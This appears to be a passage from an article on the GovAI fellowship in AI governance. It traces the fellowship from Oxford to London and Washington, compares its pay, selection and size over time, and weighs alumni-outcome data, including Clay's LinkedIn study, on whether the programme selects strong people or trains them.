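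The university answered Ough's detailed questions with the same vague statement it had released when FHI closed, and the faculty's chair declined to comment, so Ough had to reconstruct the faculty's side largely from other people's accounts. FHI had a reputation for being difficult. Its staff travelled without risk assessments, used the wrong email system and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

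The faculty and FHI also had a deeper disagreement about what counted as good work. The faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. FHI conceded in its final report that it had put too little effort into university politics. These accounts are compatible, since an institute can be careless about rules that are also unusually burdensome.

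The fellowship had already left the university when FHI closed, and GovAI published a summary of its 2024 winter fellows' work a month later. FHI replaced its website with a short statement and links to archived copies, which makes the fellowship's early years harder to trace.

### Summer and Winter Fellowships

After leaving the university, GovAI stayed in the city of Oxford for several years before moving away. It brought its summer fellows to Oxford in 2023, again for three months. By then it advertised a stipend and visa sponsorship, and chose fellows through a written application, a paid work test and an interview. It had also started a Winter Fellowship, so there were two cohorts a year.

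The group moved its UK office to King's Cross in central London in April 2025. That October it started a third cohort, in Washington, DC, for people who wanted to work on American policy. It described the Washington fellowship as bipartisan and sought fellows from different political backgrounds. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* offered $18,000 and was open only to people who already had the right to work in the United States.

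GovAI (2026) counted 81 fellows for 2025, but Garfinkel gave the number as 74 in the introduction to the same annual report. GovAI did not explain the difference. The count of 81 fits better with the growth rates GovAI gave, which imply 36 fellows in 2024 and about 100 planned for 2026.

All the early fellows on record did research. In the summer of 2026, GovAI added an "Applied Track" in London for people who wanted other kinds of work, because the field's organisations were short of managers, operations and communications staff, and people who could deal with policymakers. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* allowed applicants to propose their own projects, such as organising an event or planning a new organisation's communications. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* described projects that GovAI or its partners would pitch. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government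 body that tests advanced AI, had supplied at least one project in summer 2026.

In November 2026 GovAI was taking applications for three summer fellowships, two in London (one for research and one for applied work) and one in Washington. Applications for all three were due by 22 November, and the fellowships run from 7 June to 27 August 2027. The winter cohorts in both cities start on 18 January 2027.

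### How the terms changed

The table compares the original fellowship with the 2026 summer programmes. The London column is based on GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, and the Washington column on its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*.

| | Oxford, 2019–2020 | London, 2026 | Washington, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About three months | Three months | Three months |
| Pay | Unknown | £12,000 and help with travel | $21,000 and help with travel |
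| Visas | Unknown | Three-month work visas available | None; fellows need the right to work in the US |
| Selection stages | Unknown | Written application, 20-minute automated test, paid work test, interview | Written application, abstract reasoning test, interviews and reference checks |
| Supervision | Anderljung supervised some fellows; otherwise unknown | A supervisor for each fellow, with weekly meetings | A supervisor for each fellow, with weekly meetings |
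| Places | Five in 2019, seven in 2020 | Most of about 100 planned for the year | About 20 in a cohort |

The length is the only term that clearly stayed the same. The London stipend comes to about £1,000 a week.

The kind of fellow GovAI seeks has changed more visibly. In 2019 it expected doctoral students or postdocs. By 2026 it was looking for anyone from early-career applicants to established professionals, and the Washington programme welcomed promising undergraduates. GovAI also published four selection criteria: the quality of a person's work, relevant expertise, judgement about which projects are worth doing, and "team fit", which includes a serious interest in a career in the field. London fellows on the research track spend two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal with their supervisor. This resembles the exercise Anderljung described, in which new fellows wrote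 down several ideas before choosing one.

Supervision must work differently at this size. GovAI had more core researchers than fellows in both early years. In 2025 it had 81 fellows, about 27 in each cohort, and ended the year with 17 researchers. It now draws supervisors from its wider network as well as its staff, and employs research managers to coach the fellows. According to a recent advertisement, a manager in Washington would be responsible for around ten fellows from each cohort.

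Even so, places have not kept up with demand. GovAI reported 9,700 applications in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. Dividing 81 places by 18,000 gives an acceptance rate of about 0.45%, compared with under 2% in 2019 and around 5% in 2020. The estimate is rough because some people may have applied more than once and some of the year's applications were presumably for places in 2026. The number of applications is also a poor measure of their quality. But unless these problems are very large, the fellowship has become several times more selective than it was at Oxford.

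### Where the alumni work

GovAI reported in its review of 2025 that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, including AI safety. GovAI did not say how many people it had information about or which cohorts it had counted, so it is unclear whether the figure includes anyone from 2019 or 2020. Fellows who finished in the second half of 2025 could not yet have been out of the fellowship for a year.

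GovAI also reports that fellows from 2025 went to the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several think tanks. A longer list on its history and impact page includes the US Senate, the EU AI Office and RAND, an American policy research organisation. That list covers alumni of all GovAI's career programmes, including year-long visitors and people on part-time courses, without numbers for each employer. It therefore shows that these careers are possible after a GovAI programme, but not how common they are.

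An outside analysis, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships on AI safety or governance. Clay went through their LinkedIn profiles by hand and recorded which other fellowships they had done. The sample includes 118 people from GovAI, but Clay does not divide them by year. Even if all twelve Oxford fellows were included, they would make up only about a tenth of the GovAI group.

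| | GovAI | All nine fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 118 | 647 |
| Did another fellowship before | 15 (12.7%) | 80 (12.4%) |
| Did another fellowship after | 12 (10.2%) | 72 (11.1%) |
| Did another at either time | 24 (20.3%) | 139 (21.5%) |

Clay thought it inefficient for more than a tenth of fellows to go on to another programme of similar seniority. A reader disagreed and compared them to undergraduates who try several internships before they graduate. The comparison seems fair for someone changing careers, who may need six months to do it. For GovAI, the figure also means that roughly nine in ten fellows did not go on to another fellowship, or at least did not list one.

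Clay's other finding, that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, is less reliable. It covers all nine fellowships together, and Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools and a personal judgement of which jobs counted. It doesn't contradict GovAI's 60%, which includes only longer-term jobs in governance and excludes people who had moved into AI safety.

The LinkedIn sample is also incomplete, and Clay estimated that it contained between a third and a half of all alumni. As with the early fellows, those who left the field are probably harder to find, so the true share still working on AI safety could be lower than 80%. But senior people might remove the entry to avoid unwanted messages, which could make the true share higher.

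### Selection or training

None of these figures measures how much the fellowship contributed. GovAI accepts a very small share of applicants, after testing their reasoning and work and asking whether they seriously want a career in AI governance. Many of those it accepts would probably have found a job in the field anyway.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 80 people complete the fellowship and 48 of them have a job in AI governance a year later. The published figure would be 60%, regardless of how many would have found such a job without the fellowship. If 40 would have, the fellowship added eight people to the field, but if only 16 would have, it added 32.

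GovAI's case for the programme is that governments, companies and think tanks are short of people who understand AI, and that supervised research, seminars and contacts prepare fellows to fill the gap. The pay and visas also matter, because some people could not otherwise afford three months in London or legally work there. Clay's finding that only about one in eight GovAI alumni listed an earlier fellowship offers some support, since it suggests that the programme draws most of its people from outside the field's established network. The evidence is limited, though, because people often leave less prestigious schemes off their profiles, and someone can be well known in a field without having held a fellowship in it.

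The fellowship could also be useful in ways other than adding people to the field. A fellow who would have entered the field in three years might enter it now. Some alumni of GovAI's programmes have started organisations, including the Safe AI Forum, which arranges international discussions of AI safety. Employers save effort if GovAI has already found and tested good candidates. Selection is part of that service, so counting only the training would understate the benefit to employers. The distinction between selection and training would still matter to an applicant deciding whether three months at GovAI would improve their prospects.

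GovAI could test this by comparing the later careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of fellows who narrowly got one. The two groups should be similar, so a large difference would be evidence that the fellowship had helped. GovAI would learn little from this about the strongest fellows, who might have succeeded anyway or might have gained the most. Some rejected applicants would also join other fellowships, and the comparison would then measure GovAI's advantage over those fellowships rather than the value of doing a fellowship at all.

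The small number of fellows also makes the fellowship's effect hard to measure. If 60% of fellows and 50% of near misses found jobs in the field, a study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GovAI would need about four years to reach that number at 100 fellows a year, even if it could include every fellow. A comparison of the twelve fellows from 2019 and 2020 with twelve near misses could not distinguish a gap of ten percentage points from chance.
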